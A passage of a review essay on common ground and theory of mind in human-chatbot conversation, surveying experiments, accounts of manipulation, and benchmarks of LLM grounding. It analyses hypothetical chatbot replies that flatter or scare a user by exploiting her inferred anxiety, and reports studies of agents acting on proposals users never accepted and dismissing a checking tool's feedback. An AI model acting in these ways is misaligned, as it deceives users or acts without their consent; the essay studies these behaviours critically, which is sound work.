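Experiments provide more direct support. The University of Edinburgh's *Testing a memory-based view of common ground?* describes a study by Horton (2007) in which participants completed words from clues given by two partners. One partner's clue might have prompted "banjo", for example. Participants later named a picture of a banjo faster if that partner was in the room, even though the partner had no part in the naming task. Participants had no listener to tailor the word to, so the partner's presence seems to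 have worked purely as a memory cue.

Horton and Spieler (2007) found that older speakers, unlike younger ones, gave descriptions of similar length to familiar and unfamiliar partners. This fits the memory account, since memory often declines with age. It would also fit Horton and Keysar's account if age makes the effortful check harder.

The two sides now disagree less than their labels suggest. Both accept that people adapt to listeners, that they sometimes fall back on their own perspective, and that detailed reasoning about a listener's beliefs is too slow to guide every phrase. They still disagree mainly about timing, and about whether simple information about the listener can shape an utterance from the start or only correct it.

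Memory cues may be especially misleading between people who know each other well, because they associate each other with so many topics. Keysar's Multilingualism and Decision-Making Lab at the University of Chicago lists work proposing that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate.

### Talking to machines

People adapt to machines too. Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, use the term *partner model* for a user's idea of what a machine can understand and do in conversation. It is the counterpart of the system's user model. They cite evidence that a machine's accent can influence people's word choice, such as whether they say "lift" or "elevator".

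Their own experiment resembles the triangle study. Participants in Ireland described pictures to a speech agent, a set of recordings that the experimenters presented as a live partner. The target, such as a small bone, sometimes appeared with a larger bone that both the participant and the agent could see, and sometimes with one that only the participant could see. If people closely tailored their descriptions to the agent's view, they would say "small" mostly when the agent could see both bones.

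Participants said "small" whether or not the agent could see the larger bone, but rarely when there was no second bone. The researchers estimated that the odds of saying it were about twice as high when the agent could see the larger bone, with a plausible range from almost no difference to about four times. What participants could see clearly affected what they said, but what the agent could see had at most a modest effect.

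The speakers also had little reason to be careful, since an agent that can see only one bone will still pick the right one when asked for "the small bone". People talking to a machine that kept choosing the wrong object might behave quite differently.

The experiment also varied the agent's speech, with 30 participants hearing a fluent agent and 26 hearing one that began with "uh" or "um". Before the task, both groups rated the agent's competence and dependability similarly. Afterwards, ratings of the fluent agent had fallen, while ratings of the hesitant one had hardly changed. Hesitation therefore affected people's partner models, but its effect on their descriptions was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

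### Good fit without a rich model

A remark that suits its listener is weak evidence that the speaker has a rich model of that listener's mind. The speaker may have said what suited herself, remembered one fact, or followed an association. The listener's reactions may also have helped her adjust the remark. Clark and Krych, in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, filmed people directing a partner who was building Lego models. Directors watched for signs of understanding and changed their sentences midway when necessary, and pairs were much slower when the director couldn't see the partner's workspace. Instructions that end up suiting the builder may therefore have begun as a poor guess. A message can likewise persuade people whose beliefs the speaker has never considered.

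Selective tailoring that these shortcuts don't easily explain is better evidence. In *Compensating for an Inattentive Audience*, speakers learned names for cartoon monsters together with two partners, then described the monsters to them. Speakers gave fuller descriptions to a partner who had been inattentive while they were learning the names, but not to one who had been inattentive only during an earlier, unrelated task. Both partners had been in the room for the names, so presence alone can't explain the difference. Speakers seem to have kept track of what a particular person had probably missed, although a vivid memory of that person not paying attention might be enough to produce the effect.

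The same standard applies to a chatbot that gives a simple explanation of compound interest to someone who asked in simple words. It may have estimated what the user knows, or it may have learned that simple questions usually get simple answers. A better test would have two users ask the same question in the same words, after one of them had misread a step earlier in the conversation. If the chatbot explained that step more fully to that user alone, this would be stronger evidence that it had estimated what each user knew.

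## What separates mutual understanding from exploiting a person's beliefs?

Suppose a chatbot correctly infers that a user has misread the interest rate on a loan. It could point out the mistake, or it could recommend the loan and rely on her not noticing.

The second reply would be *exploitative belief-tracking*, which means using an estimate of a person's beliefs or weaknesses to get a result the person hasn't accepted, by means that work only if the person doesn't notice them. Research on meaning, child development and manipulation helps turn that definition into tests for particular replies.

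### Telling someone and getting them to think

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) imagines leaving a man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect the man. The detective may well form the intended belief, but nobody has told him anything. The trick also depends on the detective not knowing who left the handkerchief. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* points out, he would believe something quite different if he knew.

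On Grice's account, a speaker who means something by an utterance intends three things:

- The utterance will have some effect on the audience, such as a new belief.
- The audience will recognize this intention.
- That recognition will help to produce the effect.

Grice adds that the recognition must be "a reason and not merely a cause". He imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognizes a certain grunt as an attempt to make him blush. The recognition causes the blush, but the man can't control it, so Grice doesn't think the grunt means anything.

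Grice's theory is about meaning, and many honest acts fall outside it. If someone shows Mr. X a photograph of his wife being overly familiar with another man, Mr. X will draw his own conclusion whether or not he recognizes why he was shown it. Grice therefore denies that the photograph means anything in his sense, but showing it can still be honest. The parts of the theory that help distinguish honest influence from exploitation are that the speaker's intention is open and that it gives the listener a reason.

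### Reading minds and sharing goals

*Shared intentionality* (Tomasello and Carpenter, 2007) contrasts reading another's mind with sharing a goal. Chimpanzees know what others can see, and they go after contested food only when a dominant rival can't see it. Human infants also know what others see, but from before their first birthday they try to share attention with an adult too, so that both look at the same thing while "knowing together" that they are doing so.

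In a 2004 experiment, Hare and Tomasello compared two cues that showed apes which bucket contained hidden food. When a person helpfully pointed to the bucket, the apes didn't understand the hint. When a person who had been competing with them strained to reach the same bucket, they found the food, although the outstretched arm looked much the same. Tomasello and Carpenter interpret this to mean that the apes understood someone wanting the food for himself, but not someone trying to inform them. Fourteen-month-old children understand the helpful point in a similar game.

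Skill at reading intentions may not be enough for collaboration. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues argue that collaboration also requires a motivation to share psychological states. A salesman, for example, can read a customer perfectly without sharing any of the customer's goals. The paper's claim about apes is open to dispute, and one of the studies behind it followed only three chimpanzees, but the distinction between reading intentions and sharing psychological states doesn't depend on that claim.

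According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*, partners who jointly commit to a goal ("Want to X?", "Sure") also have the right to rebuke each other for not playing their part. But if a system secretly estimates a person's beliefs, she can't object to the estimate because she doesn't know it exists.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

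*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential account of the first kind. It defines manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. A person who doesn't know about an influence can't take it into account as she would other considerations. The paper cites a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertising. If it had, a teenager would have seen an advertisement when she felt insecure without knowing why it appeared then.

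Some manipulation is obvious. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but point out that it fails for guilt trips. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the influence. That seems wrong about nagging, since a teenager who keeps asking for a new phone isn't hiding anything and may still get it.

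Trickery accounts cover more than false beliefs. In 1996 Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. A guilt trip violates the ideal for emotions by producing more guilt than the person's conduct deserves. Nagging is still hard to explain this way, since a nagged parent may end up with no false belief or unsuitable emotion.

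Accounts that define manipulation as pressure cover nagging but leave out lies told without pressure. In 1978, Joel Rudinow included both kinds, proposing that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Noggle proposed in 2025 that both kinds induce mistakes, because pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment. Other philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case.

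Many accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend something, which also makes them difficult to apply to machines. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation by AI along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence a person if doing so is a way to raise its reward in training. For a chatbot trained on users' ratings, a reply could improve the user's mood, which could lead to a thumbs-up and so a higher reward. Having an incentive doesn't guarantee that the system will act on it.

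Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This definition doesn't require the system to have an inner life, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could instead be imputed from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or the foreseeable effects.

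*Covertness* is how unaware the person is of the attempt to change them. Judging *harm* requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared, and people often change without a chatbot's influence. People also disagree about which changes are harmful, especially in politics.

### Four tests

It is possible to examine an influence without first settling what the system intends. Four questions do most of the work:

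- **Openness:** would the influence still work if the user knew which inference it rested on?
- **Correction:** can the user see the inference and amend it?
- **Purpose:** does the answer serve aims that the user holds or accepts?
- **Route:** does it change the user's beliefs through evidence, or through a weakness?

The idea of openness comes from Grice's handkerchief example and from Susser and colleagues' account of hidden influence. Alan Strudler's wording is the closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him on influence that works "only because the person is unaware" of the chain of events behind it.

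Correction has the least support in the literature on manipulation. It comes mainly from the repairs people make in grounding and from the right of partners in a joint activity to object. It is worth including because even a well-meant estimate of a person's beliefs can be wrong.

The criterion of purpose draws on Tomasello and Carpenter's idea of shared goals and on Grice's later principle that a contribution should fit the "accepted purpose" of the conversation. Carroll and colleagues add that people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

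Route follows Grice's distinction between reasons and causes, Noggle's ideals and Rudinow's remark about weakness. An appeal to emotion doesn't automatically fail. Graphic smoking warnings work partly through fear, but fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer.

A reply that fails both Openness and Purpose is exploitative belief-tracking. One that fails Route is manipulative, even if everyone can see what is going on. A reply that fails only Correction is neither exploitative nor manipulative, but the inference isn't common ground.

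Carroll and colleagues observe that a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent can include accidents. One bad reply is therefore weak evidence about a system, much weaker than a pattern of them.

### One business plan, four replies

Dana is thinking of spending her $30,000 savings on a coffee cart. She sends a chatbot her plan and asks whether it will work. She expects to sell 60 cups a day and make $3 on each, which gives her $180 to set against daily costs of $150. But she has left out the $100 a day she must pay for her spot, so she would actually lose $70 a day. The chatbot correctly estimates that she is anxious about the plan and hopes to hear that it is fine. It could use that estimate in at least four ways:

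- **Check-in:** The chatbot says that she sounds nervous, and that it may be misreading her. It then points out the missing fee and the $70 loss, and says she would need to sell 84 cups a day to break even.
- **Quiet adjustment:** It gives the same figures but starts with what is good about the plan and words the bad news gently. It doesn't mention her nerves.
- **Scare:** It leaves out the fee and tells her stories about people who lost their savings and their marriages over a café, because an anxious person is likely to give up.
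- **Compliment:** It calls the plan brilliant and says that all great founders have doubts.

| Reply | Openness | Correction | Purpose | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Quiet adjustment | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Scare | fail | fail | partial | fail |
| Compliment | fail | fail | fail | fail |

After the check-in, Dana can say that she isn't nervous and always writes like that. The chatbot can then drop its estimate that she is nervous, and the fee is still $100.

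Telling Dana about the quiet adjustment also wouldn't undermine it, since learning why the chatbot chose gentle wording wouldn't change the figures. But Dana can't correct the chatbot's estimate of her state of mind if she can't see it. If the chatbot had mistaken her good manners for anxiety, she might get padded answers for months.

The scare might save her $30,000, so it partly passes Purpose. But she asked for an assessment, and the chatbot tried to make the decision for her. If she knew it had picked those stories because anxious people give up, she would probably ask for numbers instead. She also never learns about the fee, so she can't look for a cheaper spot. Every story could be true, as in a similar example from Carroll and colleagues, in which someone stops a traveler from boarding a plane by mentioning real crashes.

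The compliment depends even more on secrecy. Dana received it because she seemed nervous, so she learns nothing about coffee carts from it. She might still give it a thumbs-up, but if she knew the reason for it, she would see at once that it was uninformative.

Dana can't apply the Openness test herself because she doesn't know what the chatbot has inferred. Researchers could approximate it by showing some users the inference alongside the reply and checking whether the reply still has the same effect.

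### White lies, teachers and requests for flattery

The quiet adjustment is a form of tact, which usually passes Openness, but a white lie fails it. If a guest says the overcooked fish was delicious, the host feels better only as long as she doesn't know the guest was protecting her feelings. The lie also fails Route because it gives her a false belief, yet few people would condemn the guest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen counts soothing people's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation. He concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad, because it makes social life easier. A less drastic response is to decide whether something is manipulation separately from whether it is wrong. The white lie is a small manipulation that most hosts would forgive. Dana would find the same lie about her plan harder to forgive, because she asked in order to decide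 what to do with her savings.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation threatens autonomy, people's ability to make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy need empirical evidence. A failed test identifies a kind of influence but doesn't show how much damage it did.

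Suppose a teacher notices that a pupil thinks a quarter is bigger than a third because four is bigger than three. Without mentioning this, she gives him a problem about sharing a pizza. He doesn't know what she thinks he believes, so the exercise fails Correction. It passes the other tests because he is there to learn fractions and the pizza problem would work just as well if he knew why she had chosen it. Carroll and colleagues note that software that chooses the order of math exercises would be useless if it didn't aim to change students' beliefs.

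The teacher's estimate still needs checking, because the pupil may have misread the question and not need a week of pizza problems. Tricking a student into taking a course, by contrast, fails Route even if the course later opens up new careers and the student is grateful.

The last case is a user who openly asks for flattery. Suppose that an hour before signing the contract for the cart, Dana writes, "Don't criticize it. Just tell me it's brilliant, I need a boost." The chatbot spots the missing fee, says nothing about it, and calls the plan brilliant.

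This passes Openness, because Dana knows why she is getting the praise. It also passes Correction, since she stated what she wanted and can change her mind. Whether it passes Route is less clear. The praise lifts her mood without evidence, but she chose that effect, much as people choose a sad film, and she has no reason to take it as an assessment. Carroll and colleagues count influence as persuasion if the person is aware of it and meaningfully assents, so on their view the chatbot hasn't manipulated her.

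The reply is still sycophantic because it doesn't mention the missing $100-a-day fee, which she should know about before she signs. So sycophancy need not be manipulation. A better reply could give her the boost and mention the fee in one sentence.

Purpose is the hardest test to apply here, because Dana wants encouragement now and presumably also wants to keep her savings. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what influence they want, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. That would help, but it wouldn't settle cases where the two answers conflict. It also wouldn't justify serving every aim, since some users want to hurt people.

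### Does better theory of mind favor the manipulator?

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes the possible benefits and risks if language models infer people's mental states. The first three areas in the table concern individual users, and the rest concern groups.

| Area | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Work out what a vague request is for | Act on a wrong guess, or serve a harmful goal |
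| Conversation | Explain things at the right level | Give some users worse information, or deceive them |
| Empathy and human-likeness | Offer better support, for example to elderly people | Encourage oversharing and dependence |
| Collective interests | Predict how an answer will affect different people | Gain too much influence over people's relationships |
| Cooperation and competition | Help people work together | Give people with better assistants an unfair advantage |
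| Moral judgment | Consider what someone intended before blaming them | Reproduce human biases about intentions |

Some of these risks come from bad estimates of what a user thinks or wants. In one of Street's examples, a user complains about their boss and an assistant takes this as a wish to resign. Better theory of mind would help prevent such mistakes, but it could make other problems worse, because a model that predicts how a reply will make someone feel can more easily please them at the expense of their long-term goals. Street gives the example of a voter who wants to choose the best candidate but prefers answers that don't challenge their biases.

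Research on people and simulated agents partly supports the worry. Street cites studies in which ringleader bullies had better theory of mind than their followers or victims. In a simulated negotiation game, agents that could reason through more levels of "I think that you think" scored higher, up to the fifth level. These findings show that the ability can help a competitor, but not how often chatbots will use it against their users.

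According to a 2026 argument, theory of mind may help defenders more than manipulators. An AI agent that deals with strangers has to notice when one of them is trying to cheat it. Recognizing hostile intent is a pattern-recognition problem, while successful manipulation also requires sustaining a deception and adapting it as the target responds. Manipulation is arguably harder, and recognizing an attack could be enough for the agent to end the conversation or warn others. If so, an equal improvement in theory of mind on both sides would favor the defender.

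This conjecture needs experiments, and there are reasons to doubt it. Some manipulation takes very little work. Wahlster's automated travel agent only had to put two resorts at the top of a list. A defender also has to avoid false alarms, since an agent that treats every sales pitch as an attack won't get much done.

The argument also assumes that the defender and the manipulator are different systems. When Dana's own assistant flatters her, the flatterer is also the one in the conversation that best models her mind, so defenders could have an advantage only if a second system checked the assistant's replies for her.

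## Do language models build common ground with their users?

A chatbot that can't tell what a user means can ask, or it can guess and carry on. Suppose Dana asks how much her coffee cart would make in a month without saying how many days a week she plans to open. A friend would probably ask her, but a chatbot may well assume a number and give her a total.

Brennan reserves the term "common ground" for people, so as she uses it, Dana and the chatbot can't have any. Most researchers set aside whether the term applies and study behavior. They look at whether a model checks its understanding as people do, and whether its later messages depend on what it and its partner have already settled.

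### Counting grounding acts

A *grounding act* is a message, or part of one, that helps to show whether the people in a conversation have understood each other. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds:

- A *clarification* asks what an earlier message meant. A student says she leads her class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?"
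- An *acknowledgment*, such as "I see", counts only if the message does nothing else.
- A *follow-up* asks for more about something the speaker has already understood, such as "Are you happy about the new position?"

Clarifications and follow-ups are easy to confuse, but putting "OK" in front of the question helps to tell them apart. "OK, are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up. "OK, do you mean the job in Leeds?" sounds odd, so it is probably a clarification.

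Researchers label a small sample of messages by hand, then prompt a language model to label the rest. Shaikh and colleagues used GPT-4, which scored 0.89 against the human labels (1 is perfect) when the prompt included examples. Without examples, it scored only 0.40 on clarifications. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used the same method with GPT-5.2 to find clarifications ("which red piece?"), repairs and acceptances in conversations about a puzzle.

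### Early chatbots and preference training

*Grounding Gaps* used 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader spoke, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own next message, so the person and the model were replying to the same thing.

GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages and the model in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3% of their messages, and the model never did.

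Models also need to ask questions at the right moments. The researchers measured agreement on timing with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two speakers agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Two people replying to the same emotional support conversations scored about 0.38, so even people often disagree about when to ask. GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 0.12 for follow-ups and 0 for clarifications. When the researchers told it to ask more questions, it asked follow-ups in 42% of its messages, far more than people did. Its agreement with people rose to 0.26 for follow-ups but fell slightly below chance for clarifications.

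The researchers also looked for a cause in preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that raters like. In one widely used set of paired answers, 14% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18% of the rejected ones. That makes sense if raters judge one reply at a time, because they see a question in place of an answer and never see the better answer it might have led to.

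As Mistral 7B, a small open model, received more preference training, the timing of its grounding acts moved further from people's (an average correlation of -0.79). Earlier training on following instructions had no clear effect. The evidence that preference training makes models ask less is more mixed. Several Llama models produced 7% to 12% fewer grounding acts after it, while Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions but produced more acknowledgments.

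### What chat logs show

GPT-3.5 stood in for a human expert in those conversations, which isn't how most people use a chatbot. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of real use from two sources. The first, WildChat, contains conversations between OpenAI's models and people who shared their data in return for free access. The second is Bing Chat. The paper also examines MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person played the assistant.

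They added several acts to the list, including repairs ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python") and *overresponses*, which give more than the user reasonably asked for. GPT-4o-mini did the labeling, with somewhat lower accuracy than GPT-4 had on the simpler list (0.75).

| | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
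| User turns that repair a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that overrespond | 45% | 5% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

The paper's best-known result compares chatbots with their own users, who have a different role in the conversation. The chatbots were three times less likely than the users to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up. When people played the assistant, they clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the chatbots.

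The difference in repairs is harder to dismiss. Human assistants and chatbots asked equally few questions, but users rarely had to correct the humans and corrected the chatbots six times as often. The logs covered different tasks, which may explain part of this difference. The chatbots also acknowledged users frequently, so users often read some version of "I understand" shortly before having to correct the chatbot.

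Early misunderstandings predicted later ones. A WildChat conversation had a 12% chance of starting with a user's attempt to fix a misunderstanding, and after one such attempt, the chance of another on the next turn was 30%. For Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. The first misunderstanding may not have caused the second, because a difficult task or a confusing request could cause both. Some users started over, and among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions repeated or reworded a request from the previous half hour.

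The same paper introduced RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. The researchers trained a small model to predict, from the request alone, what the user would do after the chatbot replied, and kept the requests for which its predictions were confident and correct. To pass, a chatbot must ask a clarifying question where the user would have run into trouble, ask a follow-up where the user would have built on the answer, and just answer the rest. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for a clarifying question, while a request to convert one type of Rust code to another doesn't.

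GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models tested averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They almost never asked questions, passing 96% of the tasks that needed no question and 2% of those that did. A small Llama model scored 54% when the researchers used their predictor to tell it when to ask and what kind of question to use.

These scores probably make the problem look worse than it is. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing a clarifying question, though many people would rather see a list of common causes first. Part of Llama's improvement comes from how the tasks were selected, since a predictor of the same kind chose them.

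Newer models differ widely in how often they ask users for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three of them through 100 sessions each of office work that lacked some necessary information, and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came, on average, 43% of the way through the task, after it had already done a good deal of work based on a guess. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so noticing that information is missing may not be the main difficulty.

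### Playing the matching game with a model

Counting questions misses much of grounding. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, pairs of people matched tangrams, and their descriptions shrank to a few words because each pair could rely on what it had already worked out. Researchers have now repeated the game with models that process both text and images.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of 12 baskets that have no obvious names. A director described them in order over text chat, and a matcher tried to pick them out of a set of 16. Each pair played four rounds. The model was GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest, with its reasoning turned off so it would reply quickly.

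| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | about 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | -5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | about 85% | -15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | no clear change |

Human pairs got better at the task while using fewer words. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and a director in another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". Pairs of models used about three times as many words as human pairs in the first round, and didn't use fewer in later rounds. Where a human matcher would type "got it", the model would confirm that it had placed the "tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles". Sometimes the model matcher still chose the wrong basket after an exchange of questions and corrections.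 These results seem to support Traum's doubts about repetition as evidence of understanding.

People rated their human partners between 4.25 and 4.88 out of 5 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability, but rated the model below 3. Some human matchers tried asking the model clarifying questions but gave up.

The falling accuracy is weaker evidence about grounding than it seems, because in later rounds the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which is an error in tracking a list. When Zeng and colleagues turned reasoning on for pairs of models, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% in every round, although they ran each setting only once or twice. The descriptions remained long, however, so reasoning seems to have improved accuracy more than it helped the models build common ground.

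### Success without a pact

Two models can do well at a tangram game without forming the conceptual pacts that human partners form. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of tangram games. The agents found the right figure in 95% of rounds and the people in 99.8%. Near the end of a game, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents used about 90% as many.

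The agents reused each other's words. To test whether this depended on having played together, the researchers built fake pairs by combining rounds from two different games, matched for the figure and the stage of play. If partners share words because they have played together, the fake pairs should share fewer. For people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were almost seven times higher in real pairs. For the agents, about 98% of turns contained shared wording whether the pair was real or fake. Two agents that had never played together would both have written something like "three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle", while a human pair called a figure "the batman".

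This control is clever but inconclusive for the agents. Their turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with about 7 for people, and two descriptions as long as the agents' will nearly always share some words. The agents' games also ended early if one of them gave away the answer, so they had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions. The absence of shortening is the more convincing result, because people had begun to shorten their descriptions by the second time they mentioned a figure.

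High scores can also come from copying. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, had pairs of models work out which of their photographs they had in common. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 points out of 18, close to the human score of 16.6. But the models tended to adopt whatever answers their partner announced, which helps only when both players need the same answers. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points out of 6 higher in those rounds, while people's scores barely changed. Telling GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses reduced the difference to about a quarter of a point.

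Describing things is only one part of working together. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four puzzles in which the partners had different information or different tools:

- **Tangrams (34% solved):** One agent sees the correct order of four symbols, and only the other can place them.
- **Map (55%):** One sees the map, and the other has to move across it.
- **Grid (73%):** Both see the same grid, but one can place only X's and the other only O's.
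- **Scenes (80%):** Each sees a version of a picture with different objects missing.

The agents solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles. The clearest sign of failure was not using feedback, which happened in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. In one grid puzzle, a checking tool reported a remaining mistake, but the agents wrongly agreed that their grids matched perfectly and that the tool was at fault. Hernandez and Wilson also saw agents give up correct answers and defer to a partner.

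Adding instructions aimed at these failures raised the success rate to 70.5%. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and it also checked the transcripts for errors, so the exact percentages may be a poor guide to newer agents.

### Making long messages expensive

Talking takes effort, so people have a reason to shorten their descriptions. A model has no such reason unless somebody gives it one, which Wang and colleagues deliberately did not do.

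In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a speaker model write four descriptions of the same picture and a listener model guess the picture from each. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that was longer or had failed. The training used no human conversations that showed descriptions getting shorter. Unlike the assistant trained to predict a user's reply, the speaker had no separate model of its listener.

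The trained speaker then played with people. During a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The reward had to include both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer during the game. When the speaker was trained only for brevity, a simulated listener's success was close to chance.

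So models can learn to use a shared history, and ordinary chatbots are probably wordy largely because of how developers train them. It is less certain that these short labels were true pacts, because nobody brought in a new listener halfway through to see if the speaker would return to fuller descriptions.

In Vaduguru and colleagues' game, a message succeeds when the listener picks the picture the speaker had in mind. But they warn that if success for a shopping assistant means making a sale, the shortest successful message may leave out what is wrong with the product.

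### When is a guess good enough?

The principle of least collaborative effort partly supports the objection that a model that guesses correctly has no need to ask, since people often try a rough phrase and fix it only if it fails. Let *p* be the chance that a guess is wrong, *L* the harm from a wrong guess and *c* the effort of asking and answering a question, with *L* and *c* measured on the same scale. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

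Presuming common ground saves effort for both the Rust conversion and a request for a birthday poem. For the conversion, *p* is tiny and a question would waste the programmer's time. For the poem, *p* may be large, but *L* is small because the user can see at once that the poem is too soppy and ask for a funny one, which takes no longer than answering a question about tone.

Current agents still need to ask questions because they often guess wrong about what users mean. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents with search tools could work out what a user was referring to in 400 examples. The best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, was right 67% of the time, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 was right 63% of the time. Everyday requests may be easier than those in the benchmark, but even if an agent were wrong only a tenth of the time, its users would need to be able to catch its mistakes.

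Whether users can correct a model's guess about them depends on how visible the guess is. Suppose Dana's cart makes $50 a day after costs, and the chatbot tells her she would make $1,500 a month. It has assumed she will open all 30 days. If she plans to open on only 22, the correct figure is $1,100, but the answer gives her no sign of the assumption. Adding the five words "if you open every day" would let her spot the problem immediately.

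Besides asking or silently guessing, a chatbot can therefore state its assumption and proceed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' replies by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing that anything is missing. If a stated assumption is right, Dana has to do almost nothing. If the chatbot had silently guessed correctly, she wouldn't have known, so she would have had to check the calculation or take it on trust.

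An assistant's hidden guesses about its user can do more harm when it has a memory and can act on its own. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline all cold sales pitches from now on. The user ignores the offer and changes the subject. Weeks later a pitch arrives, and the assistant declines it as if the user had agreed.

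They built 160 scenarios of this kind, with versions where the user had accepted the proposal and versions where the user had ignored it. The agent was supposed to act in the first case and ask in the second. Across 24 combinations of model and memory system, the best combination got both versions right in only 23% of pairs. Having the full conversation history didn't solve the problem, and giving agents a record of their own proposals often made it worse. With one popular memory system, a Qwen model went from carrying out 26% of the ignored proposals to 53%. These were mostly small, cheap models, and larger ones may do better. But a user who never agreed to a proposal has no reason to check whether the assistant is carrying it out.

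Clarifying questions can also lead users to miss errors. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two clarifying questions. Everyone received one good answer and two that broke a requirement stated in the task. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged.

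They were especially likely to miss a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, then follow their choice but miss the one-week deadline. The questions also led to more personalized answers, so either the questions or the better fit could have made people less careful. Because the researchers planted the same number of mistakes for both groups, the experiment doesn't account for mistakes that a good question would have prevented.

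## What do language models infer about their users, and how well do they reason about beliefs?

A chatbot may estimate a user's age without asking for it. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes a dashboard that displays such estimates while people chat. Typing "Hi, how are you?" might move the estimate from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult", and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to "older adult".

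Age is a trait, but to help Dana with her coffee cart, a chatbot also has to work out what she believes, for example that $150 a day covers all her costs. Researchers have mostly studied these two abilities separately, looking for users' traits inside the network and testing reasoning about beliefs with stories and games.

### Probes and steering

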